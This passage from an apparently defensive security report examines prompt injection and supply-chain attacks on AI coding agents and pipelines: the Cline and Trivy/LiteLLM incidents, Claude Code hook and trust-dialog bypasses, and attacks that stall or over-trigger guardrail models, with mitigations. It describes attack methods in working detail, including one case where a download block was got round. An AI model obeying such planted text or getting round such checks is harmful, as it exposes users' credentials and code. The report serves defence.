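The repairs were narrow. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and blocked `ps`, the command Guan had used to list running programs and their environments. Guan replied that an agent can get the same information by reading system files, though he hadn't tried a full bypass of the fix. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan thinks Google only added warnings to the system prompt and left the agent's tools unchanged. GitHub called the Copilot flaw a known architectural limitation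 and said it was exploring further restrictions.

Later work by Elad Meged of Novee Security supports Guan's doubts about blocking one command at a time. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Meged repeatedly extracted secrets from Anthropic's own Claude Code workflow, a different product from the security reviewer. Each patch closed the hole he had reported, but he learned from it where to look next. His last method left no log entries and made no connection to a server of his own.

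Meged argues that the prompt injection was only the delivery method for these attacks. In his example, one check approves a command because it looks safe, and a later step publishes the output by default. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they leak a secret.

A test of OpenAI's Codex used a workflow in which more than one agent helps look for duplicate issues. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* says that an attacker could get the first agent to leave a file containing instructions, which the second agent then followed. The vendors have issued fixes, but Novee found similar set-ups in more than 100 public repositories.

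### What the vendors allow by default

According to Daelman, Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action both refuse by default to run for anyone without write permission to the project, but a maintainer can turn this restriction off with one setting. Daelman calls Anthropic's setting "extremely dangerous" and says that Aikido could almost always use it to leak a privileged GitHub token, even when the workflow didn't copy the issue into the prompt and Claude fetched it with a tool. Codex Action also removes the agent's administrator rights by default, and Daelman considers it vulnerable only if the maintainer changes both defaults.

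To sort strangers' issues automatically, a project has to let strangers start the agent that does the sorting. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in build pipelines, reports that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues lets any user start the agent and doesn't restrict its tools. A maintainer who copied the example would get a useful sorter without the main protection, which is a limit on who can start the agent.

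Anthropic was clearer about Claude Code Security Review. It told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and added security advice to the documentation. The warning is useful, but the limitation is odd for a security review tool, which ought to find malicious contributions.

Google's documentation recommends a configuration for workflows that process untrusted input. Meged used that configuration in his attack on Gemini CLI and found that Gemini CLI didn't enforce one of its restrictions when running a command, so maintainers who had followed Google's advice were still exposed. Google's advisory gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

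Requiring a maintainer to start the agent gives only partial protection, as the Copilot attack showed. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues report the same weakness in a proprietary assistant they tested for IBM in 2025. The assistant began work when a maintainer tagged an issue. The development team reasoned that whoever added the tag had consented to everything the assistant did next, but an attacker could hide instructions in an empty link that the maintainer couldn't see.

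A false bug report could also mislead the same assistant. If the error trace in an issue didn't match the project's code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. An attacker could get it to edit its working copy until the code contained the invented fault, and then to propose a repair based on that copy. This attack resembles the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in telemetry, and a filter for overt instructions might miss it for the same reason.

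An attacker can also change an issue after a maintainer has approved it. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, describes an attacker who waits until a maintainer assigns a legitimate issue to Copilot, immediately replaces the text, and restores the original afterwards. Reading the whole issue before assigning it would not prevent this, because the attacker's instructions are added later.

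Agents can leak private data as well as tokens. In July 2026 the security firm Noma disclosed a flaw in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* reports that an issue in an organisation's public repository could make the agent reveal data from the organisation's private ones. The data a stranger could obtain depended on what the agent could access, not on the page where it was working.

### The Cline release

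Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted every new issue. According to Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands.

Khan discovered the flaw later that month and explains it in *Clinejection*, also published under the name adnanthekhan. He tested it on a copy of the repository, using an issue title that looked like a tool error and contained an instruction to install a helper package. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline but led to code in a fork. Installing the package ran the attacker's script before Claude could inspect it.

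Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every test Khan ran, though he doesn't say how many there were. The same model was the hardest to fool in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. Khan's request fitted the task much better than most attacks do, because agents that use command-line tools often have to install something.

The sorting job had no publishing tokens. It could read the code and write to issues, and a reviewer might have considered those permissions safe. But it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. A cache stores downloaded files so that later jobs can start faster, and GitHub lets workflows on a project's main branch share one.

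An attacker couldn't overwrite files in the cache, but could push them out by filling it with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. The attacker could then save malicious files under the names the nightly job used. When that job next ran, at about 2 a.m. UTC, it would load the files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish Cline's normal releases.

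Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several times to reach Cline, and published his findings on 9 February. The company removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But someone deleted the wrong npm token, and npm's management page didn't show that the exposed one was still active.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The main program was unchanged, but installing the release also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project that users hadn't requested. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, about eight hours later. Likhith (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, estimates that 2.3.0 was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in those eight hours. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. GitHub's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates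 the severity as low.

The unauthorised release definitely happened, and Rizwan attributes it to the exposed npm token. The evidence that the thief got the token through the AI issue sorter is weaker. Khan found failed nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February with signs of cache poisoning, possibly done with his own publicly available tool. He calls the issue sorter the most obvious way in but says it is unclear how the attack began. Rizwan gives the same route as the explanation but does not identify a malicious issue. Prompt injection is therefore the likely cause, but this is unproven.

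If the theft happened when those jobs failed, it came about a month after Khan's private report and before his public disclosure. A prompt reply to the private report could have prevented it. Even after the theft, checking that the old npm token had stopped working would have prevented the release.

Cline has since removed its AI sorting workflows and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also replaced its stored npm token with a system that verifies the publishing job's identity each time, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Rizwan says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.

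### Trivy and LiteLLM

A check can expose a pipeline's tokens without reading any planted instructions. Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, looks for known vulnerabilities in software and doesn't need a language model to do so. Many projects run it automatically on their code.

According to Aqua Security (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline in late February 2026 and stole a privileged access token. The security firm Integrity360 says the weak point was a pull-request workflow and the attacker was an autonomous AI bot called hackerbot-claw. The attack didn't depend on misleading a model in Trivy's pipeline.

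Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. According to the vulnerability record reproduced by Mondoo, the replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with a working token could have stolen the new credentials. This may explain how the attackers kept their access.

On 19 March the attackers published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, which was available for about three hours. They also altered trivy-action and setup-trivy, two components that projects use to run Trivy in GitHub workflows. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) reports that the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 trivy-action version tags and all seven setup-trivy tags to malware that steals credentials. The altered trivy-action tags stayed up for about 12 hours. On 22 March the attackers added malicious container images labelled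 0.69.5 and 0.69.6.

A version tag can be moved to different code, so a project that had chosen an old, trusted version of trivy-action could still receive the malware. A workflow can avoid this by specifying a commit hash instead. The hash is calculated from the contents, so an attacker can't redirect it to other code.

LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models from many providers, ran the Trivy scanner in its pipeline. Integrity360 says that the project hadn't pinned Trivy to a specific version and that the malicious version stole the project's PyPI publishing token. A scanner doesn't need that token, but any program in a job can usually read the secrets in the job's environment, so the malware had the same access as the scanner the maintainers trusted.

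On 24 March attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which collected credentials and files from the computers where they ran and sent them to a remote server. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the releases were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. A later LiteLLM account reports no signs of tampering in the last 20 versions the team checked. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advises anyone who installed and ran the malicious releases to replace every credential available to them.

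LiteLLM says only that it believes Trivy was the source. GitLab's advisory and Integrity360 treat the connection as established. The timing and LiteLLM's use of Trivy in its pipeline fit that explanation well. Unlike the Gemini and Copilot tests, these were real thefts, followed by malware that reached the public. A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented them.

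### GitHub's December 2025 change

Khan reports that since 8 December 2025, a `pull_request_target` job has always used the workflow file from the project's default branch, normally the main version of the code. Before that, an attacker could aim a pull request at another branch and trigger the workflow there. Khan's attack on Copilot used this method by creating a branch that an outsider's pull request could then target. GitHub blocked that particular route in May 2025, and the December change blocked the method more generally.

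The change would also help a project that had repaired a dangerous workflow on its main branch but left the old version on another. It wouldn't have stopped PromptPwnd or the Cline attack, because both started from issues and used workflows the maintainers were actively running. Cline added its issue sorter 13 days after the change took effect.

The rule wouldn't have stopped Comment and Control either. Guan's attacks on Gemini and Copilot began with issues, and his attack on Claude needed only a malicious title in a pull request that the current workflow would review. The Trivy attack came more than two months after the change, so the change evidently didn't protect that workflow. LiteLLM ran the compromised scanner in its own approved pipeline, where there was nothing for the rule to block.

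A change in how GitHub clears full caches had made the Cline attack easier. Until 20 November 2025, GitHub removed excess files only once every 24 hours. It then began removing them as soon as a cache passed its limit. According to Khan, this meant an attacker could force out the genuine files and replace them within minutes, during a single run of the issue sorter.

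## Hooks and pushed events in coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code run checks through hooks on a developer's own computer, whereas build pipelines run them on a project's servers. Some agents can also receive alerts and chat messages that nobody asked them to read. A hook can let an outsider run code without misleading the model, and a pushed alert lets an outsider choose when the model reads planted text.

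### How hook output reaches the model

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists the points at which Claude Code can run a hook, including the start of a session and before and after a tool call. Claude Code gives the hook details of the event, such as the command the agent is about to run. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it and return a reason to the model. Anthropic's suggested uses include reformatting code after each edit and stopping the agent from changing sensitive files.

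A hook can also add text to the agent's context. One of Anthropic's example hooks runs a project's tests after each edit and returns the full test output if any fail. Claude Code puts this output in a system reminder, a block of text that its software adds to the conversation. The developer doesn't see this block in the chat.

Test output can include text from outsiders. A contributor can write a test that fails with any message, and a downloaded library can print whatever its author likes. The hook carries that text into the context, much as the shop's alert rule carried the username. Claude Code neutralises any reminder tags inside the text, so an attacker can't end the block early. The planted text could still look official because the block normally holds the software's own notes. However, Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the text's wording matters more than its location.

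Some hooks use a second model to make a decision, such as whether Claude has finished a task. If the second model's answer is no, Claude Code passes the model's reason to Claude as its next instruction. A planted message in the test output could therefore reach Claude in the second model's words, as the false fix reached Cursor through Seer.

### Project settings that run code

Command hooks run with the user's permissions and usually inherit the user's environment variables, which may include keys. Developers can define hooks in their own settings or in the project file `.claude/settings.json`. Teams commit this file to the repository so that everyone who clones the project gets the same checks.

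As a result, anyone who can change the repository can choose commands that run on other people's computers. An outsider could add a hook to an otherwise useful pull request, or publish an attractive project and wait for developers to download it. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), researchers at the security firm Check Point, point out in *Caught in the Hook* that reviewers tend to treat configuration files as metadata and check them less carefully than code. They found three ways to attack Claude Code through project files.

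They first added a hook that opened the calculator app at the start of a session. Claude Code showed its usual dialog for confirming that they trusted the files in the folder. The dialog mentioned running files "with your permission", so they expected another prompt before the hook ran. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they clicked "Yes, proceed". An attacker could replace the calculator command with one that took control of the computer.

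Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 by rewriting the warning. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), a copy of the vendor's advisory, the old wording didn't make clear that accepting would let Claude Code run files without asking again. Hooks still run once the developer accepts. The new warning better informs developers, but they have to decide before Claude Code can help them inspect the project.

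The second attack didn't require the developer to accept anything. A project can list MCP servers and the commands that start them in a file called `.mcp.json`. Claude Code normally asked before running those commands, but two options in the project's settings could approve the servers in advance, to save teammates from setting them up by hand. An attacker could therefore supply both the command and its approval. When the researchers tried this, the calculator opened on top of the unanswered dialog.

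This flaw is recorded as CVE-2025-59536 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes it as code running before the user accepted the trust dialog, and lists 1.0.111 as the first fixed version. That entry doesn't cover the hook attack, which Anthropic handled in a separate advisory. Since the fix, Claude Code has waited for the user's approval even when the project's settings approve the servers.

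The third attack changed the address where Claude Code sends model requests. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the developer's API key, before the developer answered the dialog. An attacker who set the address to their own server would receive the key.

Donenfeld and Vanunu also used such a key to reach files that a team shared in an Anthropic workspace. The interface blocked downloads of uploaded files, so they asked Claude to make a copy and downloaded that. Anthropic's December 2025 fix delays all requests until the developer accepts the dialog. As described, the fix would presumably still allow the key to be sent to an attacker's server once the developer accepts.

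The settings file is partly a program, so opening a project can run code chosen by the project's author. Even a model that resisted every planted instruction wouldn't have prevented these attacks, as with the malicious Trivy release.

### Later ways around the trust dialog

Claude Code also ran several Git commands before showing the dialog. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, by Nizry, showed that this was dangerous because a project's local Git configuration can name programs for Git to run, and an attacker could name a malicious one. An ordinary clone doesn't copy that configuration, so the attacker would have to share the whole folder some other way, such as in an archive. Anthropic removed one of these commands, but Nizry found that another could also run an attacker's program.

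Nizry found two project settings that also ran commands before the dialog, one of them a hook. A normal clone does include those settings. Anthropic had patched all of these problems by version 2.0.71, in December 2025.

More bypasses followed in 2026. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), published in March, describes a flaw in which Claude Code read the project's permission settings before deciding whether to show the dialog. According to GitLab, a repository could select the mode that skips permission checks, which made Claude Code silently skip the dialog. NIST's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes a repository with a Git file that pointed to a folder the developer had already trusted. Claude Code treated the new project as trusted and ran its hooks immediately. The attacker had to know or guess the trusted folder's path. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84.

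In both 2026 cases, files from the repository determined whether Claude Code prompted the user about that repository. This mistake is hard to avoid completely because a coding agent reads settings from many places at startup, and some of those settings affect how it reads the others.

Accepting a trust prompt can let a repository's code run before the developer types a request, even when the prompt works correctly. Datadog Security Labs found this in tests of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In Claude Code, a project setting changed where the computer looked for programs, so a routine call to Git ran a program of the same name from the repository.

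Claude Code shows no trust dialog when a script starts it with the `-p` option. Anthropic explains that Claude Code then treats the folder as trusted, so hooks committed to the repository run even if nobody has approved the folder. Anthropic recommends reviewing the settings files first or turning hooks off on the command line. Turning them off in the user's own settings isn't enough, because a project's settings can turn them back on.

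### Who may push an event

A Claude Code channel is an MCP server that sends events into an open session. In the walkthrough in Anthropic's *Channels reference*, a small program receives a message that a software build has failed and forwards it to Claude, which may start reading files and running commands in response. Channels are still a research preview. A user has to enable each channel for each session, and on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans an organisation's owner has to allow channels first.

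Approved channel plugins accept messages only from a list of permitted senders. To join the list through Telegram or Discord, a person messages the channel's bot, which replies with a code. The user then approves that code in the Claude Code session. Anthropic says the plugins silently drop messages from everyone else.

Developers who build their own channels have to write the sender check themselves. Anthropic warns that "an ungated channel is a prompt injection vector" because anyone who can reach it can send text to Claude. It also advises checking the individual sender instead of the chat room, because a room check would let every member of a permitted group send instructions.

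Anthropic's full example accepts or rejects messages based on the `X-Sender` header. Any program that can reach the channel can put a permitted name in that header. This check is adequate for a demonstration on one computer, but a channel on the open internet would need something harder to forge, such as a signature made with a secret key.

If a channel supports it, Claude Code can also send permission requests to the user's phone, and anyone on the sender list can approve them. Adding a monitoring bot to that list could therefore give it approval authority it doesn't need. Each reply must include a random five-letter code for the open request, which makes it hard for a stranger to approve a command by planting text in an alert. CodeBuddy's *Channels* describes the same pairing process for another coding agent, where the sender list also covers both messages and approvals.

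According to Cursor's *Automations*, Cursor can start a new agent run when someone posts in a connected public Slack channel, or when a program sends a request to a private web address that Cursor creates for the automation. Public Slack channels are open to the workspace's members, so being able to post in one may be enough to start an agent. A private address limits who can send requests, but not what a permitted service copies into them.

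Cursor also supports events from Sentry and PagerDuty, a service that notifies staff of incidents. A new Sentry issue can start an agent that looks for the cause and proposes a fix. In Tenet's attack, a developer had to ask the agent about the planted error. With this trigger, a stranger who has the site's public key could start the agent as well as write what it reads.

The harm would depend on what the run can access. Cursor says an automation without a repository doesn't clone any code, but it can still use Slack and MCP tools.

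### A verified sender and an unknown author

Checking a message's sender shows who delivered it, but someone else may have written the text. In chat, the sender is usually also the author, so if Telegram reports that a message came from a developer's account, the developer probably typed it.

A monitoring alert is different because it can contain text that a stranger wrote. Suppose the invented shop's monitoring service signs every alert, and the agent accepts only alerts with a valid signature. The signature proves that the service sent the alert and that nobody changed it on the way. But the stranger's sentence is still in the username field, because the service accurately copied what the stranger typed.

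A person can create the same problem by pasting an error message into a chat. The message passes the sender check because it comes from a trusted colleague, even though a stranger wrote part of it. Anthropic's advice to check the sender instead of the room would not prevent this, and it would not catch planted text in an alert posted by a trusted bot.

Sender checks are still useful because they stop an outsider from inventing an entire alert, including its title, severity and recommended repair. The outsider can then write only in the fields that the monitoring service copies from outside. In a login alert this may be a single username, but in a Sentry report it can be nearly everything, so verifying that a report came from Sentry gives much less protection.

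Claude Code labels each pushed event with the name of the channel that delivered it. To show who wrote the text, the channel would also have to mark which parts came from outsiders. Software could then remove the marked text or restrict the agent's tools.

### Alerts that an agent fetches and alerts that start it

The same planted text can be more dangerous in an alert that starts an agent than in one that waits for someone to ask.

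| | Agent fetches the alert on request | Alert enters an open session | Alert starts a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The person asking chooses | The attacker can choose, while the session is open | The attacker can choose |
| Attempts | Limited by how often someone asks | Repeated, but several alerts may arrive together | Each alert can be a new attempt |
| Person | Someone is usually waiting for the answer | The person who opened the session may have left | Often nobody is watching |

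Text planted in a log may go unread for weeks. In that time the log could expire and the text disappear, and any malicious package it names has to stay online. An attacker who can trigger an alert can choose the timing, such as soon after publishing the package or in the middle of the night. If the alert arrives in an open session, the attacker may also benefit from files and permissions the developer has already given the agent, although an outsider usually can't tell what those are.

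Repeated runs can turn a low success rate into a serious risk. If a planted text worked in 2% of runs and each run was independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 40% after 25 runs and 87% after 100. Real runs are not fully independent, because a model that resists a text once may resist it every time. However, an attacker can change the wording between attempts.

Repeated alerts don't always give an attacker separate attempts. Anthropic says that if several events arrive while Claude is busy, Claude Code delivers them together on the next turn. Copies of a planted text could then make it less convincing, as they did in Emerging Evaluations Project's test. Sentry groups similar errors into one issue, so if a run starts only when a new issue appears, an attacker would have to vary the errors to trigger another run. Limiting runs per hour would further reduce attempts but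 could delay the response to a real incident.

Someone who asks an agent about an alert knows the agent is working on it and may notice a strange answer. This protection is limited because the agent in Tenet's Cloudflare attack reported the problem as resolved. In an open Claude Code session with nobody at the keyboard, the agent pauses when it needs permission. Anthropic offers a mode for unattended work that skips most permission prompts, but advises using it only in trusted environments. A session that reads alerts containing strangers' text does not fit that description well.

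Approving commands from a phone keeps a person involved, but that person sees less than someone at the computer. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code cut the preview of a command's arguments to 200 characters, so an attacker could have hidden the harmful part at the end of a long command. Newer versions send up to 3,500 characters of each argument and show the beginning and end of anything longer. The request still shows only the proposed tool call, so the person may have to open the session to see which alert led to it.

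Hooks can help protect unattended sessions too. Anthropic says a hook's refusal normally blocks a tool call even when the user has turned off permission prompts, so a team could use a hook to stop an agent started by an event from installing packages. For strict limits, Anthropic recommends permission rules instead, because the filter that selects which commands a hook checks is "best-effort".

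## Guardrails that can be stalled or made to over-block

A permission rule allows or refuses a command according to a written pattern. Many teams also have a guardrail model judge each action, because it can catch dangers that no rule covers. This gives attackers a second model to target. They can stop the agent's work just by making the guardrail very slow or causing it to block harmless actions.

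### Waiting for a verdict

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes checks on the user's request, on the final output and around tool calls, as well as a pause for human approval before actions such as shell commands. When a check comes before a tool call, the agent normally waits for the result, so a slow check delays the call and a wrong refusal blocks it.

Fixed rules, which compare tool names, permissions or wording with a list, are the fastest kind of check, but they can't assess whether a permitted command makes sense for the task. They can also stall if they use regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks in which certain combinations of pattern and input take an extremely long time to evaluate.

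A small classifier scores text and blocks anything above a threshold. It doesn't write an explanation, so planted text can't make it produce a long one. However, classifiers often miss unfamiliar attacks, as the commercial filters did with instructions hidden in cloud logs.

The third kind of guardrail is a language model that reasons in text. It reads the user's request, the material the agent has fetched and the proposed action, then writes an analysis and a verdict. This lets it judge the action in context, but a longer analysis takes more time, and its length depends partly on fetched material that a stranger may have written.

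Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automatic checks. According to Anthropic, one component scans tool output and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack, while a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6 checks each action before it runs. According to byteflare-co's Japanese translation of Anthropic's post, the classifier first gives a one-token answer and reasons at length only about actions it flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool output, so text planted in a log can't reach it directly, although the agent might copy some of that text into a command.

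### Very long analyses

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether planted text can make a reasoning guardrail write so much that the agent stalls. The attacker can write something the agent will read, such as a web page or a file in a code repository, but can't see the guardrail's instructions or change its settings.

Earlier slowdown attacks mostly gave a model a distracting problem or a string of text designed to prolong its answer. Six of these lengthened a guardrail's analysis by at most 20%, because the guardrail treated the planted text as material to inspect. Zhou and colleagues' text looks like a safety assessment form. The guardrail is meant to complete such assessments, so it fills in the planted form, sometimes repeatedly. In one example, about 800 characters of planted text led to more than 50,000 characters of analysis.

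The researchers developed the text on one open guardrail model, TS-Guard-8B, then tested it on that model and seven others with tasks from three agent benchmarks. The models' analyses of it were 13 to 63 times as long as their analyses of harmless text of the same length. The increase was largest for DeepSeek-V3.2 (63 times), TS-Guard-8B (50 times) and Kimi-K2.5 (34 times). Claude 3.5 Haiku's analyses were up to 28 times as long. Some of the models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

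They also attacked guardrails in four complete agent systems:

| Agent system | Guardrail | Where the text was planted | Average increase in tokens | Average increase in delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a coding agent | The agent's own model rates each action | README file | 25.9× | Not reported |
| LangGraph, several cooperating agents | NeMo Guardrails | Tool output | 9.7× | 10.3× |
| BrowserGym, a web agent | WebGuard | Hidden text on a page | 39.3× | 27.6× |
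| OSWorld, a desktop agent | ShieldAgent | Text the agent observes | 18.4× | 14.4× |

The 148-fold delay reported in the paper comes from a single check in LangGraph that took more than 12 minutes. The effect in LangGraph varied by subject, from an average of 12.3 times as many tokens on healthcare tasks to 1.3 times as many on legal ones.

The paper reports that guardrail time for an OpenHands task could rise from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. This appears to be an estimate, calculated by multiplying 138 seconds (15 actions at 9.2 seconds each) by the 25.9-fold increase in tokens. The real delay could be much shorter, because the normal analysis was only about 84 tokens long and probably accounted for just part of the 9.2 seconds. The paper also reports using 20 coding tasks, but its results table counts only three for each place where text was planted.

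Zhou and colleagues say that OpenHands and Claude Code's auto mode both have the agent's own model assess its actions. But Anthropic describes auto mode as using a separate classifier that receives no tool output, so the OpenHands result may not apply to auto mode.

The desktop result is weak evidence of what an outsider could do. ShieldAgent is trained to give a brief analysis and a one-word verdict, and the researchers got long output by forcing the model to continue past its normal stopping point. An attacker who can only plant text cannot do that. If anything, ShieldAgent shows that training a guardrail to answer briefly helps protect it.

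### Agents in the same queue

Suppose, using invented numbers, that several agents share a guardrail that handles one check at a time and normally takes 1 second per check. An attacker makes 5% of the checks take 60 seconds each. The mean time per check rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 3.95 seconds, so the guardrail can complete about 911 checks an hour instead of 3,600. If the agents request 1,800 checks an hour, half the guardrail's normal capacity, nearly 900 are still waiting after the first hour, and most of those are ordinary checks that the attacker did not slow down.

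Zhou and colleagues measured a similar effect in LangGraph, where a supervising agent gave work to four others that shared one guardrail. When one agent's material contained the planted text, the others waited 113–146 seconds and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%. This slowdown is serious but well short of the paralysis the paper describes.

Real services may have little spare capacity to absorb such an attack. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) warns that teams often give guardrails only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the guardrail reaches its limit first when traffic rises. It recommends running independent checks in parallel, so the agent waits only for the slowest. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work, and one stalled check can still hold up the agent.

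### Forced false alarms

An attacker can also stop work by making a guardrail reject harmless requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) showed this in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* by adding short pieces of text to a user's prompts. Using the internal parameters of Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, they produced texts of about 30 characters that made it block over 97% of safe requests. Without access to the parameters, they still reached about 85%, but no more than 16% against GPT-4o.

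The attacker in this study had to alter the template that the user's software adds to each request, for example by breaking into the user's computer or offering a malicious template for download. Someone who can only write to a log has less control over where the text appears, and in most of the tests a random position made the attack less effective. Both defences tested lowered the attack's success rate, but left the classifier catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly blocking more than 10% of safe ones.

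Later work moved the hostile text into documents, which outsiders can write more easily. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes planted documents that make a question-answering system refuse chosen questions. Including a forbidden request often wasn't enough, because the model could ignore it and answer from the other documents. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text in retrieved documents could trigger refusals of harmless questions, depending on the model, the subject and the amount of harmful text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes planted text that leads to vague answers full of caveats, which a team monitoring only explicit refusals would miss.

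The security firm ESET reports on its news site, WeLiveSecurity, that a Russia-aligned group put a request for help building a nuclear weapon into a comment in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The comment has no effect when the script runs. ESET thinks the group wanted an AI code scanner to refuse to continue before reaching the malicious code, but gives no evidence that any scanner did. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) points out that ordinary pattern matching and behavioural checks still work against this trick.

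A testing feature in Claude made refusals even easier to cause. Anthropic had published a string that always triggered a refusal, so that developers could check how their software responded. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that anyone who got the string into Claude's context, for instance through a log or an error trace, could stop the model. If the application sent the earlier conversation with each new request, every later request would fail until someone removed the string. Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026, but any text that reliably causes a refusal can cause the same repeated failures if the application keeps resending it.

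A guardrail can end an agent's work even when every block is correct. *Claude Code Auto Mode* says that auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In a scripted run there is no user to ask, so Claude Code ends the session, according to claudefa.st. An attacker could therefore stop an unattended investigation by planting text that gets the agent to propose a forbidden action three times in a row. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier that blocks actions may also block harmless ones, which would count towards the same limits.

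Adding more guardrails makes false alarms more common. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* calculates that five checks in a row, each 90% accurate, would block 41% of legitimate traffic. This assumes that each check independently rejects 10% of legitimate requests. To meet Splunk's target of under 2% in total, each check could reject only about 0.4%. Attackers can also mislead detectors into approving hostile text.

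### When a check times out

A time limit stops a guardrail from delaying an agent forever. If the guardrail hasn't returned a verdict by then, the software must either let the action go ahead (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

Zhou and colleagues tested the web agent with a 30-second limit on safety checks, either allowing an action when its check timed out (failing open) or blocking it (failing closed). Without an attack, the agent completed 5 of 10 shopping tasks. Under attack, it completed 6 when checks failed open, a difference that could easily be chance. In one of those tasks, 10 checks timed out over 11 steps, and the agent submitted a payment without a safety review. When checks failed closed, the software blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed 3 tasks.

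The paper concludes that the attacker wins whether a stalled guardrail fails open or closed. Both policies cause some loss, but the losses are rarely equal. A customer can usually place a blocked order later, while an unreviewed payment or deletion may be hard to undo. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to combine an attack that stalls the guardrail with one that makes the agent do something harmful. In the LangGraph tests, a guardrail that ran out of tokens passed malicious content it would normally have blocked.

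Failing closed is therefore the better default for state-changing actions. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, from a small open-source project, takes this approach and allows only some low-risk reads to continue when a component fails. Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?* recommends failing closed for safety checks but says that checks on tone or formatting may fail open. Even a web request that changes nothing can carry a stolen password in its address, so a team shouldn't let every read through.

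Failing closed is hardest to justify when delay causes damage, as with an agent that restarts crashed services, but letting every action through would still be a poor choice. When the guardrail doesn't respond, a fixed rule could approve a few reversible repairs and send everything else to a person. An attacker could waste that person's time, but couldn't get an arbitrary command approved by stalling the guardrail.

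A software default may determine this choice before the team has thought about it. When a check fails to run, Mend's guardrail library continues by default and records the failure in its results. Developers have to turn on a strict setting to get an error they can use to block the action. WeLiveSecurity advises further checks when a code scanner gives no answer, just as a triage model's refusal shouldn't close an alert.

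### Time limits, input caps and separate queues

Two other obvious defences, an injection classifier and a more capable guardrail model, did poorly in *From Shield to Target*. ProtectAI's injection classifier scored the planted texts below 0.001, which means almost certainly harmless. According to the paper, more capable guardrail models write even longer analyses because they follow the planted form more faithfully, but the evidence is mixed. In the web test, the attack increased the delay 28-fold with GPT-4o-mini but only 7-fold with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

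Time and token limits at least make the time and compute used by each check predictable. In the illustration above, a 5-second limit would cut the mean check time from 3.95 to 1.2 seconds and restore the guardrail to about 83% of its capacity, but one check in 20 would still end without a verdict. A very short limit would also interrupt legitimate analyses of difficult cases. *OTora* (2026), which studies slowdown attacks on agents themselves, describes the same problem with monitoring, where strict thresholds cause false alarms and loose ones let a slow attack continue.

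Input caps limit how much outside text the guardrail reads. They could help against a malicious JavaScript package, described by WeLiveSecurity, that put tens of thousands of copies of one phrase before its harmful code, apparently to fill a scanner's context. They would do little against an 800-character form. A cap that silently drops the end of a file could also hide the harmful part from the guardrail, so the software should treat anything it cut off as unchecked.

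If each agent has its own queue and its own share of the guardrail's capacity, a stretched check delays only the agent that read the planted text. In the illustration, if all the stretched checks came from one agent, the others could go back to waiting about a second. Separate queues help less when many agents read the same poisoned document, such as a popular project's README, because each agent then stalls in its own queue.

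Restricting the guardrail's output addresses the cause of stalling more directly, since a model that may write only one token can't produce a long analysis. Auto mode's first stage works this way, which makes its judgement less careful. An attacker could still try to cause delays by making the agent propose suspicious actions, because those go on to the slower second stage.

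## How to assess the attack surface of a monitor

The danger a monitor adds depends on who can write the text it forwards and what the agents that read that text can do. A team can work out both before running any attacks, then test the routes that look dangerous.

### From a text field to an action

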